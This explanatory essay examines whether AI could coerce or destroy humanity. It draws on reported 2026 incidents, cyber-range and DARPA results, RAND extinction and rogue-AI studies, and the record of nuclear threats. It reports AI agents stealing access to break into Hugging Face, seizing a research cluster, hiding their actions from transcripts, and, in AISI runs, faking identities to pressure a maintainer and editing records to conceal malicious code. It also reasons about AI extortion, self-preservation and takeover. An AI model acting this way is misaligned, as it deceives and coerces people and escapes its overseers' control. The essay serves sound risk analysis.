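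Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19, more than a week after the agents had begun using stolen access to Hugging Face's systems. By then the agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI started shutting down the tests that day and connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

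Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an OpenAI team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but agents had set up a new one by July 8.

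The incident supports the concern that humans can't respond to a hostile AI they haven't noticed. The developer took days to recognise the attack, even though the agents were running on its own computers. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. If future agents got better at disguising their actions, defenders could rely less on transcripts.

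But the incident doesn't show how an AI trying to destroy something or gain power would behave. The agents had a narrow aim and sometimes obstructed one another. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its services. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests never joined the board. A single break-in also can't show how often agents attempt such attacks and fail.

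Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credit, partly to have AI agents read transcripts that were too long for people to read. METR says these agents were often unreliable. Its investigation did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

### Agents on the open internet

AISI had a similar problem in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

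| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

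AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from them. This was a much better outcome than at Hugging Face, but AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and the result depended on someone being vigilant.

Unauthorised actions occurred in about 8% of all runs and 21% of those with Mythos 5. These percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks so they appeared to have no permitted solution, but agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they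 were dealing with real people.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

AI can also find flaws for defenders to repair. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in real software without human help. The organisers had planted some of these flaws.

In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, or about 80%, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the number planted at 70, so the systems missed 16. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they fixed 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. By March 2026, the finalists had found another 83 flaws in real software in a follow-up programme, according to Cybersecurity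 Dive.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but a task could be either proving that a flaw existed or fixing one. The final used $359,000 of computing, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw fixed. This second figure is higher partly because several teams were working on the same flaws. It leaves out the cost of building the systems, but it would still be very little to pay for fixing a flaw that could stop a hospital from working.

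The systems took 45 minutes on average to write a fix, but installing fixes takes far longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an ARPA-H director as saying that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Writing fixes faster would hardly shorten these delays if most of the time goes into testing fixes and finding a time when machines can be switched off.

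The table shows how long organisations would remain exposed if an attacker and the defenders started work on a flaw on the same day. It compares the three weeks that skilled people used to need with the one day that a hypothetical AI would need.

| Sector | Days to patch | Days exposed if an attack takes 21 days to prepare | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 491 | 470 | 490 |
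| Other sectors | 60–90 | 39–69 | 59–89 |

The faster attacker adds only 20 days of exposure, which makes little difference to a hospital that was already exposed for more than a year. The greater danger to such hospitals is that AI could let many more attackers exploit their unfixed flaws.

Developers can try to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also announced Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and other companies. Suppose such a programme gives defenders a strong model 180 days before attackers have one as good. A company that takes 75 days to install fixes can fix every flaw it finds in the first 105 days before attackers catch up. If a hospital takes 491 days, even a flaw it finds on the first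 day will remain open for 311 days after attackers catch up.

Old industrial equipment may be even slower to fix. Operators often can't stop a plant to install an update, and the manufacturer may no longer provide one. Operators may have to disconnect the equipment or watch it more closely instead. But attackers usually need knowledge of the individual plant to cause a particular kind of physical damage. A model that completes "Cooling Tower" has shown that it can attack a simulated industrial system, but the test doesn't measure whether it could learn the unwritten practices of a real one.

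Defenders may also have far more to protect than attackers have to search. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the strongest AI for all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Suppose a thorough search for vulnerabilities costs $10,000 per program. A company with 1,000 programs would have to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search ten of them for $100,000. But if 50 companies used the same programs and shared the cost, each would pay $200,000.

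### Attack and defence on equal budgets

None of this evidence compares attack and defence when both sides have the same budget. In AISI's ranges, models could use up to 100 million tokens, and nobody defended the network. In DARPA's contest, teams repaired software that nobody was attacking. The Hugging Face incident involved real attackers and defenders, but the defenders had no advance warning, and neither side had a set budget.

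Valeriano thought war games and cyber ranges could fill this gap by showing how likely attacks are to succeed, but Slayton disagreed. She had asked an organiser of an American military exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He said the organisers didn't collect such data because recording every attempt would distract the attackers, and that the exercise wasn't realistic enough anyway.

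The first problem is much smaller with AI agents, since a computer can record everything they do and what it costs without interrupting them, but the second remains. A useful test would give attackers and defenders the same model and budget, then repeat the contest with the defenders given 99 times the attackers' budget. It would also have to include the delay in installing fixes, or the defenders would look safer than they are. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would be a first step.

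Such tests would also help show how much an AI could gain by threatening computer systems. Criminals already use software for extortion. Unlike someone who releases a plague, an attacker can often stop a computer attack once the victim gives in, so computer attacks suit the repeated small threats in Schwarz and Sonin's model of blackmail. But each demonstration may show defenders which flaw to fix, so an AI that wanted continuing payments would need to find new flaws faster than its victims could fix them.

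## Scenario studies: what humans and AI systems each need to survive

A threat of destruction is most useful to the side that would survive carrying it out. Christiano thought unaligned AI might have this advantage, because aligned AI has to keep people alive, but he also noted that machines depend on complicated infrastructure. No AI has yet made a serious attempt to destroy humanity, so researchers study the question through scenarios, describing a disaster and asking what it would take for it to happen.

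### Fragile people and fragile supply chains

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Air, water, food | A person dies within minutes without air, days without water and weeks without food | Need none of these, though many data centres use water for cooling |
| Heat and disease | Tolerate a narrow range of temperatures and catch diseases from one another | Overheat without cooling and can't catch diseases, but malicious software can damage them |
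| Electricity | Can live without it, though many people in modern cities would die if it failed for months | Stop as soon as it fails and the backup power runs out |
| Copies | Nobody can copy a person | Anyone with the files and enough chips can run another copy |
| Replacement | Have children, which requires no factory | Need new chips from a few specialised factories |
| Labour | Do their own | Still need people to mine, build and repair things |

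One AI system is much easier to preserve than one person. Its owner can store its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on disks in several countries. If a data centre burns down, the owner can load a copy onto chips elsewhere. The disks need no power in storage, but the system can't run until someone loads a copy onto working chips.

The human species is much harder to eliminate than AI. A few thousand human survivors could farm with simple tools and have children, but the same number of stored copies of an AI could not make a chip, which requires mines, chemical plants, electricity and some of the most complicated machines in the world.

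Few companies can supply or use the machines needed to make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest patterns on these chips. By common estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. The largest AI data centres draw roughly a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so they are hard to hide or move.

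A copy of an AI can run on far fewer chips than training it required, so an escaped AI might hide on scattered computers for some time. Because the chip industry is so concentrated, it would be hard for the AI to replace chips as they fail, but this concentration helps humans much less in finding every copy.

### People as part of an aligned AI's goal

Christiano's point about human fragility partly concerns what an AI's goal refers to. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can store a description of a paperclip in its memory, so it can keep pursuing that goal even if a plague kills everyone. But if an AI's goal is to do what Alice wants, Alice is part of the goal. If she dies, she can no longer enjoy what the AI achieves or tell it what she wants.

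An AI might try to avoid the second problem by predicting Alice's answers. Christiano said in the discussion of his post that he usually takes a person's preferences to be what they would want after ideal reflection. A commenter distinguished a person doing this reflection herself from an AI predicting the result. If the prediction were good enough, the AI could use Alice's share of the future as she would have wanted, even after her death.

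Christiano thought it was debatable whether any process of reflection would fully capture what someone wants. If Alice died, she could no longer notice that the AI had misunderstood her and correct it. She would presumably also have wanted to live.

Humans could instead write down a fixed goal for their AI. Nobody would then need to stay available to answer its questions, but the goal might be wrong, and humans would lose the flexibility that Christiano wanted them to keep.

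Unaligned AI has an advantage here only if its goal does not involve people. An AI that wanted praise from living people, for example, would need to keep some of them alive, although it might treat them badly.

### Putting people into storage

As a last resort, Christiano proposed storing people and reviving them when the danger had passed. Nobody can yet freeze and revive a whole person. People in storage would lose years with their families and could not check what their AI was doing. They would also have to trust it, or some other system, to wake them.

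Humans in storage would no longer need food or clean air but, like the machines they were trying to survive, they would need working equipment and somebody to repair it. An enemy that could not infect them might still attack the equipment.

Even so, the option of storage could make extortion less profitable. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of the world threatens a plague that would kill everyone outside storage. If humans have no storage and value the result at zero, while the AI would keep its 1%, Nash's rule gives the AI about half the world. If everyone could instead enter storage while aligned AI protected the other 99%, and humans valued this outcome at 0.6 of an undisturbed future, the unaligned AI's share would fall to about a fifth. If people disliked storage enough to value this outcome at only 0.2, the unaligned AI would get about 40%.

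### RAND's study of routes to extinction

In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by finding one.

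The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the scenarios wargames and simulations. Vermeer describes a simpler exercise in which three researchers worked out how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone. They did not ask whether an AI would want to, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

They thought nuclear weapons would probably fail to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, they couldn't hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The war would be a cataclysm, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

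Disease was a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand who might be enough for the species to recover. It would have to kill 99.99995% of eight billion people to leave only 4,000. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI's main difficulty would be people who had isolated themselves, because it would have to find another way to infect or kill them.

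Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The researchers calculated that a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. This is less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, but still an enormous amount to produce in secret. At ten million tonnes a year, for example, 300 million tonnes would take 30 years.

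The study therefore found two routes that might work, both immensely difficult. Vermeer says an AI could succeed only if it aimed to cause extinction, controlled the necessary physical systems, could get people's help while hiding its purpose, and could keep operating after society collapsed.

It would be wrong to treat these four obstacles as independent, because an AI clever enough to take control of factories might also be good at deceiving people. With a 50% chance of overcoming each obstacle, an AI would have about a 6% chance of overcoming all four if the chances were independent, but its chance could be much higher if the same abilities helped with several. The study gives no such probabilities, and expresses doubt that numerical forecasts of extinction are useful for making policy.

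Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. For these three routes at least, this supports Christiano's view that extinction is much harder to cause by accident than on purpose. The finding does not cover accidents with technologies that nobody has invented yet. A scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, likewise does not rule out human extinction, and notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped humans out if they had happened today.

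The study's strict standard matters for bargaining. Suppose a nuclear war would leave the AI with nothing and humans with a tenth of the future they would otherwise have had. Under Nash's rule, threatening such a war would get the AI 45% of the world, nearly as much as threatening extinction. If survivors could rebuild and recover nine tenths of that future, the same threat would get it only 5%. The prospect of rebuilding would hardly reassure someone who cares mainly about people alive today, so the AI could still demand a great deal from them.

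These findings are the judgement of three specialists about events that have never happened. The specialists examined dangers people already discuss, and a very capable AI might find another route. The study is most useful for identifying obstacles, such as isolated communities and the need for heavy industry, because other researchers can check whether those obstacles are weakening.

### Stopping an AI that has spread

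If an AI were already spreading, humans might have to damage infrastructure they shared with it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He argues that the impossible cases are a reason to invest now in limiting what an AI could attack.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three emergency measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and threatens catastrophe.

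The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. This could destroy the power and communications that people rely on, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack and retaliate. The AI might survive anyway, because buildings protect the electronics inside them and it could restore itself from backups. Humans would then have lost equipment they needed to fight it.

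Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies, but it would also disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and the industrial systems that many essential services use. Vermeer doubts that a complete shutdown is feasible, citing more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and humans would have to organise its removal without the internet.

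The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some could use up computing power so that it had less, while others could find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other measures and would do less damage, but the programs don't exist yet and might escape control. The restrictions that kept them safe could make them too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

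Humans would have an important advantage in such a contest because they could run their programs in whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Christiano's majority would therefore benefit from its greater resources even if its AI had to follow stricter rules.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, so prevention and planning matter most. This is reasonable for the worst case but does not apply to every rogue AI. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, which he says would probably be better when humans know where the AI is. OpenAI, for example, could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face because it controlled the computers they ran on.

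Officials would also have to identify their attacker. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, which asked participants to act as senior American security officials and advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. If officials blamed a foreign government by mistake, they might start a war and leave the AI running. An exercise like this can show which decisions people find difficult, but participants know that no lives are at stake and may choose differently in a real attack.

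### How long AI could last without people

An AI that killed everyone today would probably not last long, because people fuel and repair power stations and balance supply and demand on the grid. Some solar panels would keep working for years, but the AI would need machines to maintain the panels and the computers they powered.

Suppose the AI solved these problems but could not make new chips, and a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year. It would have 59% of its original chips left after five years and 35% after ten. The AI would therefore have time to build its own industry if it already had enough robots to start.

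The time an AI would need depends heavily on how fast robots could make more robots. If an AI had a million capable robots and needed a billion, their number would have to double ten times. This would take ten years if they doubled every year, and two and a half years if they doubled every three months. The robots would also have to do every job in the supply chain, including those that rely on skills people have never written down.

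Some forecasters expect the necessary technology soon. Vermeer cites *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, after robots have taken over much of the economy, which implies that AI could survive without people by then. That date depends on AI greatly speeding up both research and factory construction, and nobody has yet seen robots run a complete industrial supply chain without human help.

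An AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to wait, because companies already want robots that can do more kinds of work, and humans might build and pay for the machines it needed. A RAND paper on combining robotics with advanced AI finds no straightforward way for regulators to limit the risky combinations without hindering innovation. It urges governments to act before the technology is fully deployed.

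### Which side is more exposed

At present, AI is more exposed than humans to a general collapse. Humans lived without computers for nearly all of their history, and many would survive if every data centre shut down tomorrow. But even an aligned AI with perfect backups would stop if the people who maintained its machines died. Humans are more exposed to weapons that harm only living things, but for now an AI that used one to kill everybody would also lose the workers who keep it running.

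An AI's need for people to run the power stations protects humans much better against extinction than against extortion. The AI could threaten to release a disease that would kill ten million people and still leave billions to do that work. It could also threaten total destruction if it did not mind being destroyed too.

Robots that could maintain power stations and make chips would remove most of AI's disadvantage. Growing human dependence on AI could have a similar effect even without robots. If AI systems managed food deliveries, hospitals and power grids, and nobody remembered how to run these by hand, shutting down the AI could kill many people. Humans could reduce this danger by keeping manual controls and trained staff, but companies would have to pay for workers they rarely needed.

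## The historical record of nuclear threats and of leaders thought mad

No AI has yet tried to win concessions by threatening mass destruction, but several governments have had nuclear weapons for decades. If threats of destruction are as useful as bargaining theory suggests, these governments should have got their way more often than others. Two studies in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached different conclusions about whether nuclear weapons help governments do this.

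### Threats by states with and without nuclear weapons

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. In each, one state threatened to use force unless another took some action, such as withdrawing troops or releasing prisoners.

*Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, describes the data, which cover 210 threats. Some threats came from several states acting jointly, so there are 242 pairs of a challenger and a target. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

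| Who made the threat | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States with nuclear weapons, against targets without them | 16% |

After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for military strength, the stakes and other differences, the predicted success rate of threats was 29% for states with nuclear weapons and 41% for states without them. That gap was not statistically significant, so the evidence suggests that nuclear weapons made no noticeable difference, rather than that they made threats less successful. The result was the same when they also counted partial concessions and threats that worked after limited fighting as successes.

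Harder demands do not seem to explain why nuclear states failed more often. Only 51% of their demands concerned territory or who should govern, compared with 72% of other states' demands. Some of their failed demands were for things the target could easily have given up. For example, American threats did not persuade North Korea to release the ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran to release the embassy hostages in 1979.

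The size of the demand is harder to allow for. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, argues that powerful states make riskier demands, so they may fail more often than weak ones. Suppose a state can demand 20 and be sure of getting it, or demand 60 and face an even chance of success or war. A weak state that would lose 30 in a war does better to demand 20, but a strong state that would break even in a war gains 30 on average by demanding 60, even though it fails half the time.

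In Sechser's example, the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland in 1939 and invaded when Finland refused. The war may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers, but Finland eventually gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded. By the standard in *Standoffs*, his threat still failed. So a low success rate does not prove that power is useless. However, the lower stakes of most nuclear states' demands make it less likely that ambitious demands explain the whole gap.

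Hardly any of these threats were nuclear, which is a more serious limitation. The chapter lists 51 cases with a nuclear-armed challenger. Ten were successes, but they came from only seven crises, and the challengers hinted at nuclear attack in just two of those, over Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962. Among the failures, Sechser and Fuhrmann find significant nuclear brinkmanship in two crises, between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 2001–2002.

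In three of those four crises the target made at least some concession. China agreed to talks in 1969 after minor fighting, and elsewhere in their book Sechser and Fuhrmann call that case "apparently successful". But in all three the target faced other pressures too. The United States, for instance, was pressing Britain hard to leave Suez. The overall success rates are therefore good evidence about the effects of owning nuclear weapons but poor evidence about the effects of threatening to use them.

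### Nuclear superiority in crises

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied 52 pairs of opponents in crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He argues that this is because a larger arsenal reduces what a state expects to lose in a nuclear war, so the state can accept a greater risk of one.

In Ellsberg's terms, superiority raises a state's critical risk. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a state, giving way is worth 0, and nuclear war is worth −90. Its critical risk is 10%. If it could destroy enough enemy missiles to limit its loss to 40, its critical risk would rise to 20%.

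In an online exchange about the two studies, Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the superior side had won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, so superiority was no better than a coin flip. Their own table does not support this comparison, because the inferior side won only two of the other ten crises and nobody won the remaining eight. The superior side therefore did much better than the inferior one, although the table counts both the United States and the Soviet Union as winners at Suez.

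Their stronger objection is that many of the victories did not involve getting an opponent to give anything up. The table compares how the International Crisis Behavior project, the source of Kroenig's data, recorded several crises with how Sechser and Fuhrmann treat them.

| Crisis | Crisis data used by Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | American victory | Successful threat |
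| Congo, 1964 | American victory | No coercive threat: Belgian troops rescued hostages using American planes |
| Soviet–Chinese border, 1969 | Stalemate, which Kroenig changed to a Soviet victory | Failed threats under the strict definition |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995 | American victory | Deterrence: China did not attack |
| India and Pakistan, 2001 | Indian victory | Failed Indian threat |

The studies also cover different opponents. Kroenig looked at disputes between nuclear states, but only seven of the 51 cases in *Standoffs* involved one nuclear state threatening another. Nuclear superiority might therefore help a country in a dangerous confrontation with another nuclear power, even if owning the bomb does not help it bully a weaker neighbour.

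Kroenig criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's data as new and untested. He pointed out that in some of their results, states with less military power made more successful threats, and said no plausible story could account for this. But Sechser's bargaining theory offers a plausible explanation, which is that weak states may succeed more often because they ask for less. This doesn't prove the data are sound, but the odd result alone is not enough reason to reject them.

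Higgins et al. reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the link between nuclear superiority and victory depended heavily on how he classified cases and which statistical model he chose. As the title suggests, they emphasise forces that could survive an attack and strike back.

Later work suggests that nuclear coercion can sometimes work. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30% of the time. They expect a large advantage in destructive power to help most when the states had not taken each other's nuclear weapons into account before the crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different crises follow different logics, which would explain why results change with the choice of cases.

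Ruiz and Preble (2026) side with the sceptics in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, arguing that supporters of nuclear superiority confuse deterrence with compellence, which require different weapons and degrees of resolve. For a question about extortion, Sechser and Fuhrmann's definition is more useful because an extortionist wants something it does not already have. Kroenig's sample has the advantage that both sides could do catastrophic damage. A commentator at the Stimson Center thinks that any conclusion about brinkmanship rests on a few key crises, and that the Congo and Angola are not among them.

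### Nixon's secret nuclear alert

In October 1969, Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert without telling the public, his allies or his commanders why. Historians usually treat the alert as a test of his "madman theory", the idea that an opponent will concede to a leader who seems willing to do anything.

Nixon wanted to end the Vietnam War on good terms, but peace talks in Paris had stalled. He thought the Soviet Union could help. At a meeting in February 1969, he told Charles de Gaulle that the Soviets supplied 85% of North Vietnam's weapons and had great influence there (Burr and Kimball, *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, 2002).

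Nixon's officials had been discussing ways to frighten North Vietnam since January. One proposal from the military's Joint Staff was to pretend to prepare for nuclear escalation, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked for something less conspicuous. In late September, Nixon telephoned Kissinger, as planned, while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to hear that "the train had left the station", meaning that events might soon get out of control.

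The alert began on 13 October. The Air Force stopped training flights and kept more bombers ready on the ground, some loaded with nuclear weapons. The Navy sent more missile submarines to sea, and warships manoeuvred in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. Some units stopped using their radios. Orders issued on 23 October called for nuclear-armed bombers to fly patrols over eastern Alaska from 26 October.

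The White House wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert without becoming alarmed. Pentagon planners therefore decided against extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory, because they might have caused an incident. This made the alert safer but weakened the threat, because brinkmanship depends on real danger and Nixon's officials were trying to keep the danger small.

The Soviet navy noticed the American ships in the Gulf of Aden. On 17 October, Kissinger was hopeful that Dobrynin's request to see Nixon might mean a breakthrough on Vietnam. But *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) quotes a CIA memorandum of 27 October reporting no sign of acute Soviet concern, and no sign of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news or diplomacy. The Joint Chiefs ended the alert on 30 October. There was no breakthrough, and American troops went on fighting in Vietnam until 1973.

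A week after the alert, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary that its success was hard to measure because nobody had told him its objectives. Historians still cannot be certain what the objectives were, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that the editors of the State Department's documentary history found no definitive explanation in the records. The best evidence for the usual account is the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, who wrote on 17 October that Kissinger said he had signals going out around the world to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnamese.

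Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, conclude that the operation was ineffective and dangerous. Moscow gave no sign of being frightened by it. Commanders resisted or ignored some of Nixon's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he intended, partly to suit their own organisations, so some of the danger came from decisions he had not made.

Even if Soviet leaders noticed the alert, they still had to connect it with Vietnam and believe that Nixon might act. An AI that tried to frighten humans with ambiguous signals would have the same difficulty. It could state its demand openly, but that would alert the people most able to stop it.

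### Which kinds of madness help

We can learn little from Nixon's alert about leaders whom others already considered mad. Roseanne McManus has examined such leaders using case studies and statistics. She argues that extreme preferences help most when they concern only certain issues.

In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus found that a reputation for madness harmed leaders' general deterrence, their ability to discourage others from starting disputes with them. In crises that had already begun, it sometimes hurt and could help under certain conditions. Such a reputation may weaken general deterrence because countries that expect to be attacked whatever they do have less reason to hold back. Leaders don't acquire these reputations at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reputation from that of the behaviour behind it.

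Survey experiments avoid this problem, because the researcher decides which participants read about a leader who seems mad. Joshua Schwartz used them in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) and found that seeming mad gave leaders limited advantages against foreign opponents but lost them significant support at home, which could weaken their threats. But people answering questions about an imaginary crisis are not responsible for a country's survival, which is a drawback of the method.

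Humans who told their aligned AI to act recklessly might face similar opposition, because the people it was meant to protect could demand that it stop. An unaligned AI would not need voters, but if it still depended on people to run its computers, they could shut it down because it looked dangerous.

### Promising to stop

Every compellent threat includes a promise that the harm will not follow if the target gives in. The main obstacle for leaders who seem mad is that their reputation can make the threat more believable but the promise less believable.

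Christiano's example shows how much the case for conceding depends on whether humans trust the AI to stop afterwards. Suppose humans, who hold 99 points, think there is an 80% chance that the AI will attack if they refuse to hand over half the world. Refusing is then worth about 20 points on average. If they trust the AI to stop once they concede, conceding is worth 50, so they should concede. But if they think there is still a 60% chance that it will attack afterwards, conceding is also worth only 20, and they have almost no reason to give in.

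If the AI is equally likely to attack whether or not humans concede, conceding is always worse than refusing, however frightening the AI is. The force of a threat depends on how much a concession would reduce the chance of attack.

The extortionist might also spare the victim and return with another demand. If humans expected the AI to take half of what they had left, conceding would leave them with 25 points instead of 50, and their critical risk would rise from 49% to about 75%.

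Adolf Hitler, one of the leaders McManus examined, eventually faced this difficulty. In September 1938, Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, after he had called it his last territorial demand in Europe. In March 1939 he occupied Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland, and when he threatened Poland that summer, the British did not try to keep the peace by giving him another country's territory. They had at least as much reason to fear him as in 1938, but they no longer believed he would stop.

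To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev could accept because he had some reason to think Kennedy would keep his word.

An AI with strange but stable goals might be easier to trust than a human leader who seems erratic. If it already had half the world and would get nothing from the ruins, it would have a good reason not to destroy everything, and humans who understood its goals could rely on that. But they would find it much harder to rule out further demands, because the AI would be stronger than before and would still want more. If they could not tell what its goals were, they would have little reason to trust it either to refrain from destruction or to stop making demands.

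### How far the record applies to AI

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion because they cannot seize most of the things states want, using them would provoke an enormous backlash, and the challenger's survival is rarely at stake.

An unaligned AI might face none of these limits. If it could operate without human workers, a plague that killed people and left machines intact would let it take what it had demanded. It might have no allies or trading partners to lose. And if humans were about to shut it down, its survival would be at stake.

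The last point suggests that an AI might do better with deterrence than with extortion. If humans refuse an AI's demand, it still has its 1% to lose, but if they are shutting it down, it will lose that 1% anyway and so has less reason to hold back. Humans would also gain only one point by shutting it down, compared with the 49 they would save by refusing to hand over half. On those figures alone, they should leave it running if the chance that it could carry out its threat is above 1%. But if an AI left alone would become more dangerous, humans would lose far more than one point by waiting.

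The leaders in these studies also wanted to stay alive and in control. According to *Standoffs*, nuclear states made a show of force in 78% of their threats and other states in 74%, so having the bomb didn't make leaders noticeably bolder. *Standoffs* argues that leaders avoid nuclear brinkmanship because they do not want to give up control. An AI that did not mind disaster would lack this reason for caution, so the rarity of nuclear brinkmanship is weak evidence about what such an AI would do.

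The number of cases is also small. If we count each joint demand once, nuclear states succeeded in about 7 of 41 crises, or 17%. Even if these crises were a random sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 9% to 31%, and the top of that range is close to the rate for states without nuclear weapons.

The absence of nuclear war also does not show that the crises were safe. If each of Kroenig's 20 crises had carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been a 36% chance that none of them led to one. Near misses are hard to interpret too. The Hudson Institute's *Decision Time* discusses what Scott Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls": a false alarm that does not lead to a launch may show that safeguards are good or that they could easily fail.

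A crisis that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. People studying the past will therefore always find that humanity survived, whether the risks were large or small. This also makes brinkmanship look more successful than it is, because the record cannot include a threat that ended in extinction.

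## Records of ransom: ransomware and kidnapping

Criminals make threats far more often than nuclear states do, and they leave a much larger record. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so only the attackers can unlock them. Many attackers also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some now do this without encrypting any files.

Records of ransomware and kidnapping provide evidence on two claims from the theory, that people with more to lose pay more and that refusing to pay deters extortion. Refusal should work better against ransom demands than against a doomsday threat, because the criminals want money and repeat business, and their victims survive and can change their policy on paying.

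### How often victims pay

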